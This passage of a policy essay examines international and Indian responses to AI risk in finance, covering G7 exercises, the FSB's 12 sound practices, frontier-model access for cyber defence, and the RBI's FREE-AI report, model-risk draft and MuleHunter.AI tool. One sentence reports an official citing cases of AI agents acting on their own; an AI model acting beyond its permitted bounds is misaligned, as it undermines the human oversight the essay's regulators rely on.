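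When asked how AI compared with traditional methods of handling cyber threats, 44 percent of the security officers called it effective or very effective, and 41 percent called it moderately effective. But only 19 percent said their central bank had a strategy for adopting AI. The officers rated the shortage of people who understand both AI and cyber security as the biggest challenge, and their main ethical and regulatory concerns included autonomous decisions by AI. These answers support Adrian's call for guardrails better than they support the claim about adoption.

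### Japan and the Group of Seven

Adrian's example from Japan is one of domestic cooperation. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Japan's Financial Services Agency, its finance ministry and the Bank of Japan brought financial institutions and other parties together to discuss AI-related threats. The agency also launched a working group that includes technology firms, and joined the central bank in formally asking financial institutions to take short-term measures. Other countries could copy this arrangement, but it doesn't commit Japan to helping them.

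The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large advanced economies, has gone further through its Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors. In September 2025 the group published a statement on AI that explained the risks and listed questions for firms to ask themselves, such as whether they had updated their incident plans (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The statement expressly set no guidance or regulatory expectations, so it is a shared description of the problem rather than a common standard.

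The G7's exercise was more demanding. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 cross-border coordination exercise* (2026) describes an exercise, completed on 18 May, that simulated a large-scale attack on all seven countries at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities practised incident response, recovery and crisis communication, and tested improvements that came out of earlier simulations. The G7 has also adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often. The 2026 exercise is the clearest case of countries already doing something close to what Adrian wants, although the Bank of Canada's description of the scenario doesn't mention AI.

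A day later, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2026) said the expert group was mapping AI's cyber risks and opportunities in light of recent frontier models. The group would also improve information sharing "where appropriate", which leaves each member free to withhold information.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its consultation report of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is the nearest thing to an international rulebook on AI in finance, but the FSB calls the practices a menu and says it doesn't intend to set an international standard.

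Practices 1 to 4 cover governance of the whole organisation. Practices 5 to 10 cover the life cycle of an AI tool, from assessing its risk and choosing a model to monitoring its performance, as well as data, explainability and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. For cyber risk, the FSB suggests including AI scenarios in tests, sharing information and, where appropriate, using AI for defence.

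The practices are for financial institutions of all types, particularly their boards and senior managers, and don't cover central banks' own use of AI, although several FSB members are central banks. They still closely match Adrian's advice on SupTech, and they describe governance, explainability and human oversight in far more detail. A central bank could adapt them for its own tools with fairly little work, and would then have experience of following the advice it gives to banks.

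The consultation closed on 22 July, the day before Adrian's post. The FSB has since finished the work, keeping the number of practices at 12, and the Bank of Japan announced the publication of the final report in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covered the practices on 15 October, and Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices' for FS firms' AI* (2026) followed three weeks later.

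In its press release for the consultation, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help with them. One of those risks is the sudden improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws, which is why Adrian's call for cooperation is urgent.

### Bowman's case for flexibility

Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the 12 practices. She welcomed the consultation for setting out clear safeguards, but she is more cautious than Adrian about new rules. Crisanto and colleagues report that in May she asked supervisors to keep up with developments, talk regularly to banks of all sizes and review their rules in light of the industry's comments. In testimony to Congress on 4 June, she said frontier models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws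 in critical infrastructure. She also set out the Federal Reserve's position that banks should keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit their own governance and business models.

The case for proportionate rules is strong. A bank with 40 employees can't produce the same paperwork as one with 200,000, and requiring it to do so could take its only technician away from installing patches. Rules that are too detailed could also prevent banks from using better defensive tools. The FSB accepts that smaller, simpler institutions may need only some of the practices it sets out.

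Adrian and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that the whole system's resilience could depend on its weakest member. A flaw in common software is just as easy to exploit at a small bank as at a large one. But they also recommend proportionate rules for countries with few resources, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A supervisor could reduce it further by scaling requirements for documents and committees to a bank's size but giving every bank the same deadline for urgent patches. A small bank might need a supplier's help to meet the deadline, but that would still be cheaper than writing an AI strategy it doesn't need.

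### What followed by December 2026

Most of the response has been national. Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the BIS in September, reviewed authorities in 11 jurisdictions and found their advice converging, without new AI-specific rules for cyber security. The authorities want boards to decide faster, banks to patch faster and everyone to practise recovery. Hong Kong and Singapore set up task forces with industry, and Germany's supervisor created a division for short, targeted technology inspections. In British industry guidance, the time for fixing flaws is expected to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. If authorities keep borrowing from each other, they may arrive at something like a common standard without negotiating one.

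International bodies mostly issued warnings. In August, Bailey (2026) warned the G20 about the risks from frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he singled out supplier concentration as a way for cyber problems to undermine confidence across the financial system. Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, had been more specific in July when, according to Crisanto and colleagues, he called for closer international coordination on testing frontier models before release and on recovering from attacks.

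In October the IMF again warned about cyberattacks, though not in the analytical chapters of its *Global Financial Stability Report*. Georgieva's remarks at that month's meetings in Bangkok were compatible with Adrian's advice, but she proposed no additional steps for countries to take together.

No new mutual-help agreement for AI-enabled attacks seems to have followed the post by early December. Central Banking reported that the central banks of Singapore and Thailand signed an anti-fraud memorandum on the sidelines of a 2026 meeting of 11 Asia-Pacific monetary authorities, which also discussed AI. Narrower agreements like this are easier to reach because two countries with a shared fraud problem can see what each will get from the other, which is much harder in a group of 191.

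### A central bank without the best models

Access to the strongest defensive AI currently depends on companies and their home governments. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations restricted access to its most capable models for defensive work. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of these countries, including India and Japan but none in Africa or Latin America. OpenAI has a separate programme in which verified defenders face fewer restrictions.

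A hypothetical central bank in neither programme supervises 30 banks that run the same operating systems as banks elsewhere. A local company with 12 programmers wrote the software that settles payments between the 30 banks.

A country without access to the best AI models can still benefit when organisations abroad use them to find flaws in operating systems, because the manufacturers send the patches to all their customers. But attackers can also learn of a flaw from its patch. If foreign banks install the patch in two days and local banks take 20, the local banks are exposed for 18 days longer. If the delay comes from having too few technicians to test the patch, training or borrowed staff would help more than a better model.

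The payment software is a harder problem, because nobody abroad has much reason to check it. The central bank could use an open-weight model on its own computers. Attackers can download the same model on the same day, but the central bank can get the software's source code from the local company and start work immediately. It would still be behind an attacker who had managed to get access to a stronger model. Crisanto and colleagues cite a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber skills by about four to seven months.

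A foreign partner with access to that stronger model could check the software instead. It would probably find more flaws, but the code of the national payment system would have to be sent to another country, because closed models usually run on their supplier's computers. The partner would learn about each flaw it found before the local programmers had fixed it. The partner might also lose access to the model. During the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the US government let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use the strongest one again before foreign users got it back.

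The central bank should probably check the software now with the open-weight model and negotiate for a stronger check later. The agreement should specify who may see the results, when the partner must delete the code, and who will finish the work if a government orders the partner to stop. The IMF could help draft the agreement as part of its capacity development, but it can't guarantee access to the stronger model. The central bank should also make sure the local company can fix the flaws either check finds. If a strong model reports 60 serious flaws in a week and the 12 programmers can fix five a week, the central bank will have to decide which to fix first and keep the other 55 secret for up to 11 more weeks.

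## India: the press coverage and the rules for AI in finance

Two Indian business publications, Business Today and Business Standard, covered Adrian's post on the day it appeared, and Business Standard presented it as a story about India. The text of the post doesn't mention India, though it gives examples from Europe, North America and Japan. The link to India is still reasonable, because the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had published two documents on related subjects a month earlier.

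### How the outlets framed the post

Business Standard's Hindi edition (2026) reported in a headline that AI could increase financial and cyber risks and that the IMF had advised central banks to step up monitoring. The article's English title is "IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption". According to its summary, the Indian government and financial regulators are promoting AI in credit assessment, fraud detection, customer service and regulatory monitoring.

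The "as" in the English title means only that the IMF and India were acting at the same time, though a reader could easily think the IMF was reacting to what India was doing.

Business Today's *IMF warns AI could amplify financial risks* (2026) appeared about three hours earlier and was closer to the post. Its headline and summary are about central banks in general and highlight Adrian's view that AI is becoming deeply embedded in trading, lending, market infrastructure and supervision.

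Policy Circle's *AI in banking carries huge financial stability risks* goes furthest in applying the IMF's warning to India. It argues that Indian firms have adopted AI faster than regulators have learned where the models are, who supplies them and what many of them would do simultaneously in a crisis. It also says that borrowers rejected by an algorithm should be told why and be able to challenge wrong data, which Adrian doesn't ask for. It lists India's steps so far as the RBI's regulatory sandbox (a controlled setting for testing new products), a 2025 framework for AI and a fraud-detection tool. It leaves out the RBI's two documents from June 2026, which are more relevant to the IMF's requests than the sandbox.

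The IMF's 2025 note on securities markets by Lim and colleagues includes a case study of India, and the IMF's assessment of India's financial sector that year covered cyber risk.

### How much AI Indian firms were using

The best figures on AI use come from two surveys in the RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. For the larger survey, conducted between February and May 2025, the RBI's supervision department questioned 612 institutions that together held close to 90 percent of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 20.8 percent, were using or developing AI.

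Larger banks were more likely to use AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used it, and fewer than 10 percent of the larger ones did. Of 171 non-bank lenders, 27 percent used it in some way. Because big banks hold most of the assets, the overall figure understates the share of the country's banking that AI could affect. However, much of what the big banks reported using was simple, including rule-based models that don't learn from data.

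The institutions listed 583 applications in use or under development. Customer support accounted for 15.6 percent, credit underwriting for 13.7 percent, sales and marketing for 11.8 percent and cybersecurity for 10.6 percent. These figures fit Business Standard's summary fairly well, but the surveys cover only one period, so they can't show whether adoption was deepening. In the smaller survey, 67 percent of 76 firms were exploring generative AI, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots.

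The larger survey also asked the 127 users of AI about their safeguards. The numbers of institutions are calculated from the percentages.

| Safeguard | Share of AI users | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain models periodically | 37% | 47 |
| Check for bias and fairness | 35% | 44 |
| Keep a human in the loop | 28% | 36 |
| Monitor for drift | 21% | 27 |
| Keep audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Use tools that explain outputs | 15% | 19 |
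| Audit regularly | 14% | 18 |

More institutions retrained their models than checked whether the models had drifted, so some presumably retrained on a schedule without knowing whether they needed to. It is hard to tell how worrying the figure for human oversight is, because a program that suggests sales leads needs much less oversight than one that refuses loans. The low figure for audit logs is a clearer problem, because without a log, a bank and its supervisor may be unable to reconstruct why the bank refused a particular customer.

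### Seven principles and 26 recommendations

The RBI set up the committee in December 2024 under Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its members included people from HDFC Bank, Microsoft India, the technology ministry and the RBI itself. They submitted their report on 13 August 2025. It sets out seven principles, which the committee calls sutras, from the Sanskrit word for thread:

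1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People come first: AI should augment human decisions, and people should have the final say.
3. Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution.
4. Outcomes should be fair and should not discriminate.
5. The institution that deploys AI is accountable for what it does.
6. AI should be understandable by design.
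7. AI should be safe, resilient and energy-efficient.

The second principle is close to Adrian's "augment, not replace" and came almost a year before his post. The third has no counterpart in the post. Adrian expects benefits from AI but doesn't tell authorities to favour innovation when the arguments are evenly balanced.

Half of the 26 recommendations are meant to encourage AI and half to limit its risks. To encourage AI, the committee wants shared data and computing power for small institutions, AI models built in India for its financial sector, and a place to test new tools. It suggests that the RBI set aside ₹5,000 crore (about $600 million) for these measures and consider another ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. Indian models could also reduce dependence on foreign providers, which the committee sees as a possible source of systemic weakness.

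On the protective side, the committee asks each institution to have a board-approved AI policy, an inventory updated every six months, regular audits and a fallback for when a model fails. It suggests that people check a sample of an AI system's decisions, for example 1 percent, to catch a model that still runs normally but has become less accurate. The committee also wants regulators to keep a sector-wide repository so they can see where many firms rely on the same providers or use models likely to act alike.

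The recommendations are not binding until a regulator acts on them. India had made some progress towards AI rules by mid-2026. KNN India's *RBI Unveils 'Utkarsh 2029' Strategy To Strengthen Regulatory, Tech And Financial Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the RBI's strategy for the three years to March 2029 includes developing a regulatory framework for AI.

The sector-wide repository had a slower start. The committee suggested expanding an existing repository of emerging technologies, run by the RBI's innovation arm. According to *Highlights of RBI Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), only 33 regulated firms had joined it by the end of March 2026, although 86 had registered. Even if all 33 use AI, they are only about a quarter of the AI users the RBI found in 2025, too few for a regulator to map shared dependence across the sector.

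### The RBI's draft on model risk

On 24 June 2026 the RBI (2026) published draft guidance on model risk and invited comments until 24 July, the day after Adrian's post. The draft covers all models at 11 types of regulated firm, from large commercial banks to credit information companies. An earlier draft, from August 2024, covered only models used in lending.

RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a bank uses to set interest rates for borrowers. A small co-operative bank without any AI could therefore still have models to manage. The draft allows for this by letting each firm match its efforts to its size and the risks of its models.

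Under the draft, a firm should use only models listed in its inventory, and should keep retired models on the list for at least ten years. It should rank its models by risk, without letting a low score on one factor cancel a high score on another. For example, a very simple model that decides most of a bank's loans should still rank high. The board's risk committee would have to approve every high-risk model.

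Several parts deal with problems from earlier sections:

- **Explainability.** Firms should set a threshold for each AI model, with higher ones for important decisions. If a model can't be fully explained, the firm may still use it with tighter controls, such as extra testing and limits on use. This puts the RBI closer to the regulators who accept opaque models on conditions than to those who insist on explanations.
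- **Human oversight.** Firms should be able to override an AI model or switch it off. They should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, make sure that reviewers can effectively challenge the model, and periodically review how often people intervene.
- **Outside suppliers.** A firm should validate a supplier's model itself, whatever certificate the supplier provides. If the supplier discloses too little, the firm should limit its use of the model or find another way to reduce the risk.
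- **Concentration.** For important models from outside, the firm should consider the risk of depending on a few providers and of updates that change how the model behaves.

The section on human oversight is far more specific than anything in Adrian's post. Reviewing how often people override a model is especially useful, because a reviewer who never does so may not be checking the model's output. The rule that firms should not use any model that "harms" a consumer is weaker, because every credit model sometimes rejects applicants who would have repaid. The RBI would need to explain what kind of harm it means.

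The requirement to validate suppliers' models could be the hardest to meet. A bank with three technical staff can't examine a large language model in any depth, and its supplier has little reason to give a small customer more information. Such a bank might have to restrict the model to unimportant work or share a reviewer with other banks.

The biggest gap is the lack of comparison across firms. A bank that followed every paragraph would know its own models well, but doing so would not show the bank or the RBI whether 30 other banks' models would react to bad news in the same way.

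In a separate draft on data governance, the RBI set out what it expects of firms on data quality, tracing where data come from and sharing data with outside companies. This supports the guidance on models, since a firm can't validate a model properly without knowing what is in the data.

### Cyber threats and securities markets

Also in June 2026, the RBI's supervision department issued its advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) divides the advisory's main requirements into two groups: defending a firm's technology against attackers who use AI to find targets, exploit flaws and deceive staff, and governing and securing the firm's own AI. A bank needs both because a chatbot with access to customer accounts gives attackers another way in.

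The RBI's documents don't cover trading in shares and derivatives, the part of finance that Adrian worries about most. That trading is mainly the responsibility of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). The FREE-AI report notes that SEBI published a consultation paper in 2025 on guidelines for the responsible use of AI in securities markets. A bank's lending model and a fund's trading model therefore come under different regulators, even if both firms rent the same language model.

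The main measures had different status when Adrian's post appeared.

| Measure | For whom | Status on 23 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FREE-AI report, August 2025 | The whole financial sector, including regulators | Recommendations of a committee |
| SEBI's guidelines on AI, 2025 | Firms in securities markets | Published for consultation |
| Advisory on cyber threats, June 2026 | Firms the RBI regulates | Issued |
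| Guidance on model risk, June 2026 | Eleven types of firm the RBI regulates | Draft, open for comment until the next day |

### Officials both promoted AI and urged caution

Indian authorities were promoting AI, as Business Standard's summary says, but they were also warning about it. In January 2026 the government's top banking official, M. Nagaraju, urged banks to examine AI much more closely before adopting and expanding it, according to Informist's *AI models need more scrutiny before full adoption by banks* (2026).

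News Arena India's *RBI Governor warns against careless AI use* (2026) covers a speech that Sanjay Malhotra, the RBI's governor, gave to bankers on 11 August. He saw India's public digital systems, such as its identity and payment networks, as a significant advantage in adopting AI, but warned that careless use could create new forms of exclusion and instability. Telangana Today's *RBI Guv asks banks to build meaningful human oversight* (2026) reports that he wanted banks to use AI to augment human judgment, not merely replace it, and said the RBI would not accept banks blaming a model for a bad decision. This is almost the same as Adrian's principle for supervisors, but applied to banks.

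The brokerage JKBFSL's summary of the speech lists what Malhotra expected of banks immediately: a full inventory of AI models, a board-approved governance policy, explainable decisions where customers are affected, and human oversight where AI could do harm. These expectations came from the FREE-AI report. The speech isn't a regulation, but banks would be unwise to ignore it because it came from their supervisor.

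V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's Chief Economic Adviser, was more cautious. In IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026), published on 7 August, he accepts that AI will help firms judge borrowers and spot financial stress earlier. But he cites recent cases of AI agents acting on their own, and doubts that the financial sector will have time to react once a risk becomes real. He also thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about AI's economic benefits while financial markets are so enthusiastic about it. *India Needs Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (2026) reports that he also wanted to keep humans in the loop and warned against AI becoming a tool for exclusion.

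His point about time is a good objection to one of the FREE-AI recommendations. The committee wants supervisors to be lenient the first time a firm's AI fails, if the firm had proper safeguards and fixes the problem. The firm would still have to compensate its customers. The committee argues that harsh penalties would discourage firms from using AI and from reporting mistakes.

Leniency for first offenders works well when a chatbot gives a few customers the wrong fee, but less well if three banks use the same faulty credit model and all stop lending to small shops in the same week. Each bank could qualify for leniency as a first offender, even though the shops would have lost three lenders at once. The RBI could keep the leniency for prompt reporting while reserving the right to order every user of a model to stop using it at the first serious failure. Banks would then have little reason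 to hide mistakes, and the RBI wouldn't have to wait for a second failure before acting.

The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, took a position similar to Malhotra's in September. The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) quotes her as saying that "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional". She wanted decisions with more serious consequences to come with more review, more explanation and more opportunity to appeal.

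### Adrian's requests and the rules for Indian firms

The next table compares Adrian's 12 requests about regulated firms, markets and suppliers with the Indian measures described above, as they stood on 23 July 2026. The ratings are judgments. "Partly" includes measures that a committee had only recommended or a regulator had only drafted. "Absent" means none of these measures covers the request, though an Indian authority may be addressing it elsewhere.

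| Adrian's request | Indian measure | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor AI-driven trading more closely | SEBI consulted on guidelines for AI | Partly |
| Map correlation risks | FREE-AI recommends tracking models likely to act alike | Partly |
| Include AI's speed, scale and interactions in stress tests | The draft has firms test single models under stress, but not how they interact | Absent |
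| Collect better data on AI use | The RBI's 2025 surveys; a repository with 33 firms | Partly |
| Seek transparency about key models, with safeguards against model risk | Draft guidance on model risk | Partly |
| Map AI dependencies across the system | FREE-AI recommends it; few firms have joined the repository | Partly |
| Set minimum resilience standards for key providers | The draft asks for continuity terms in firms' contracts, but sets no standard for providers | Absent |
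| Plan for outages that hit many firms | Each firm plans for its own failures | Absent |
| Weigh known suppliers against concentration | The draft has firms consider it; FREE-AI wants Indian alternatives | Partly |
| Strengthen expectations for cyber resilience | June advisory | Met |
| Run system-wide exercises with AI scenarios | FREE-AI recommends drills within each firm | Absent |
| Share more information on threats | FREE-AI recommends reporting AI incidents and sharing the lessons | Partly |

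India had met one request, partly met seven and taken no measures on the other four. Finishing the guidance on model risk would be a fairly quick way to fully meet one of the seven.

All four missing items require an authority to look beyond the individual firm. The Indian measures are mostly rules for individual firms, and such rules are easier to write and enforce. For trading, the RBI and SEBI would have to work together, because a fall in share prices can quickly affect banks that have lent against shares.

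Policy Circle is partly right that AI adoption has grown faster than regulators' knowledge of it. The RBI knew in 2025 how many institutions used AI, what they used it for, and that 35 percent of survey respondents used a public cloud. But the published results don't show how many of those cloud users shared a provider.

### The RBI's own tools

None of the rules in the table cover how the RBI should govern its own AI, even though it has several AI projects. BOOM's *RBI Leans On AI For Smarter Regulation And Fraud Control* describes a supervisory analytics group that is building models to assess banks' governance, find firms vulnerable to fraud, monitor social media and predict which loans will go bad. RBI staff also have ChiRAG, an in-house generative AI tool that retrieves documents before it answers. Moneycontrol's *RBI embraces AI to tackle fraud and enhance efficiency* counts nearly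 20 mentions of AI in the annual report that describes ChiRAG.

The RBI plans to build a common platform for AI applications across the whole organisation, according to FinTech BizNews' *e-Kuber 3.0 To Be Integrated With Common Bank-wide Enterprise Platform* (2026). A shared platform would make an inventory of AI tools much easier to keep, since most of them would run in one place.

The clearest sign of rules for the RBI's own staff is a plan from May 2025. FinTech BizNews' *RBI's AI Governance Policy Framework Begins In 25-26* (2025) reports that the RBI would start work that financial year on an AI policy for its employees, vendors and outside partners, with clear guidelines on data handling, consent and security. These subjects are sensible but mostly concern protecting information. The published outline doesn't mention Adrian's requests for explainability and human oversight, which bear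 on whether anyone can question a tool's output.

The seven sutras may fill some of the gap. The committee wrote that they apply to every institution that builds, deploys or governs AI in Indian finance, which, read literally, includes the RBI. If so, its supervisors should keep the final say over their models and be able to understand the results. But the detailed recommendations on policies, inventories and audits are for regulated firms, so they give the RBI no specific duties.

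The RBI has general oversight systems that it could apply to its own AI. RBI's *Governance, Human Resources and Organisational Management* (2026) describes the Risk Monitoring Department as the second line of defence and the Inspection Department, which does internal audit, as the third. The RBI launched a new version of its incident-reporting system on 1 April 2026. A working group reported in February on whether internal auditors could use AI, which is a different question from how to audit the RBI's AI.

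The RBI therefore partly meets two of Adrian's four main requests about supervisors' own tools. The second sutra covers augmentation, and the three lines of defence and the planned policy cover some of the governance request. The published documents contain principles on explainability and human oversight, but no requirements.

Adrian also asks supervisors to build capacity, consider outside help and invest in defensive AI. The FREE-AI committee recommends training for regulators, possibly through a new AI institute, and a financial-sector body linked to India's AI Safety Institute. The RBI already has a College of Supervisors, whose programmes had 3,287 participants in 2025–26, more than twice as many as the year before, though the total doesn't show how many studied AI. The committee's advice on defensive AI is for regulated firms rather than supervisors.

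The simplest way to fill the gaps would be for the RBI to apply its draft guidance to itself. Suppose an inspector uses the RBI's model to predict bad loans at a bank, and the bank disputes the result. If the bank had used that model, the draft would call for independent validation and a person able to override the model. The RBI could give the validation to its Risk Monitoring Department and have the Inspection Department check that it was done. With more than 13,000 staff, the RBI is better able to do this than most of the co-operative banks the draft covers. Following the guidance would also show the RBI which requirements are impractical.

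### MuleHunter.AI

MuleHunter.AI searches for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. It doesn't fall clearly under either set of rules, because the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of the RBI, built it, but commercial banks run it on their own customers' accounts. Policy Circle says banks have traditionally used fixed rules and manual checks to find these accounts, and that these methods can't keep up with the number and variety of suspicious transactions. It presents the tool as a sign of what AI can do, but gives no figures on how many mule accounts the tool finds or how many honest customers it flags.

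A shopkeeper's account that receives 60 small payments in a morning and sends most of the money to a wholesaler at noon can look much like a mule account. If the tool flags the shopkeeper and the bank blocks the account, the bank is responsible. The FREE-AI committee considers that a bank using another organisation's model in its own operations isn't outsourcing, so the bank's ordinary duties apply.

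Under the draft guidance, the bank should also have examined the supplier's credibility, validated the model independently and secured audit rights for itself and its supervisor. MuleHunter.AI's supplier is a subsidiary of the RBI, which is also the supervisor, so a bank may not feel free to tell the RBI that the model is poor. The RBI would also be using its audit rights to check its own group's work. If its inspectors criticised a bank for relying on a faulty version of the tool, they would be criticising the RBI too.

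The tool could also create the kind of concentration that Adrian warns about, even if the RBI never requires anyone to use it, because banks may see it as the safe choice because of who made it. If it wrongly flags one account in 1,000, a single bank with 2 million accounts would wrongly flag 2,000 of them. If banks with 50 million accounts between them use the same version, they would wrongly flag 50,000, and a shopkeeper with accounts at two of those banks could lose access to both on the same day.

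The RBI still has good reasons to be involved. Criminals move money between banks, and small banks can't afford to build such a model. A shared tool also lets all banks benefit from an improvement at once. If each bank bought its own, the RBI would avoid its conflict of interest, but the banks would probably catch fewer criminals.

The RBI could reduce the conflict by asking a university to test each new version and by publishing how often the tool is wrong. It could also tell its inspectors in writing not to mark a bank down for choosing a different product. Explaining a block to a customer is harder, because a full list of reasons would help criminals avoid detection. The bank could instead tell the shopkeeper which payments caused the problem, ask for the invoices and have a person decide within a day whether to unblock the account.
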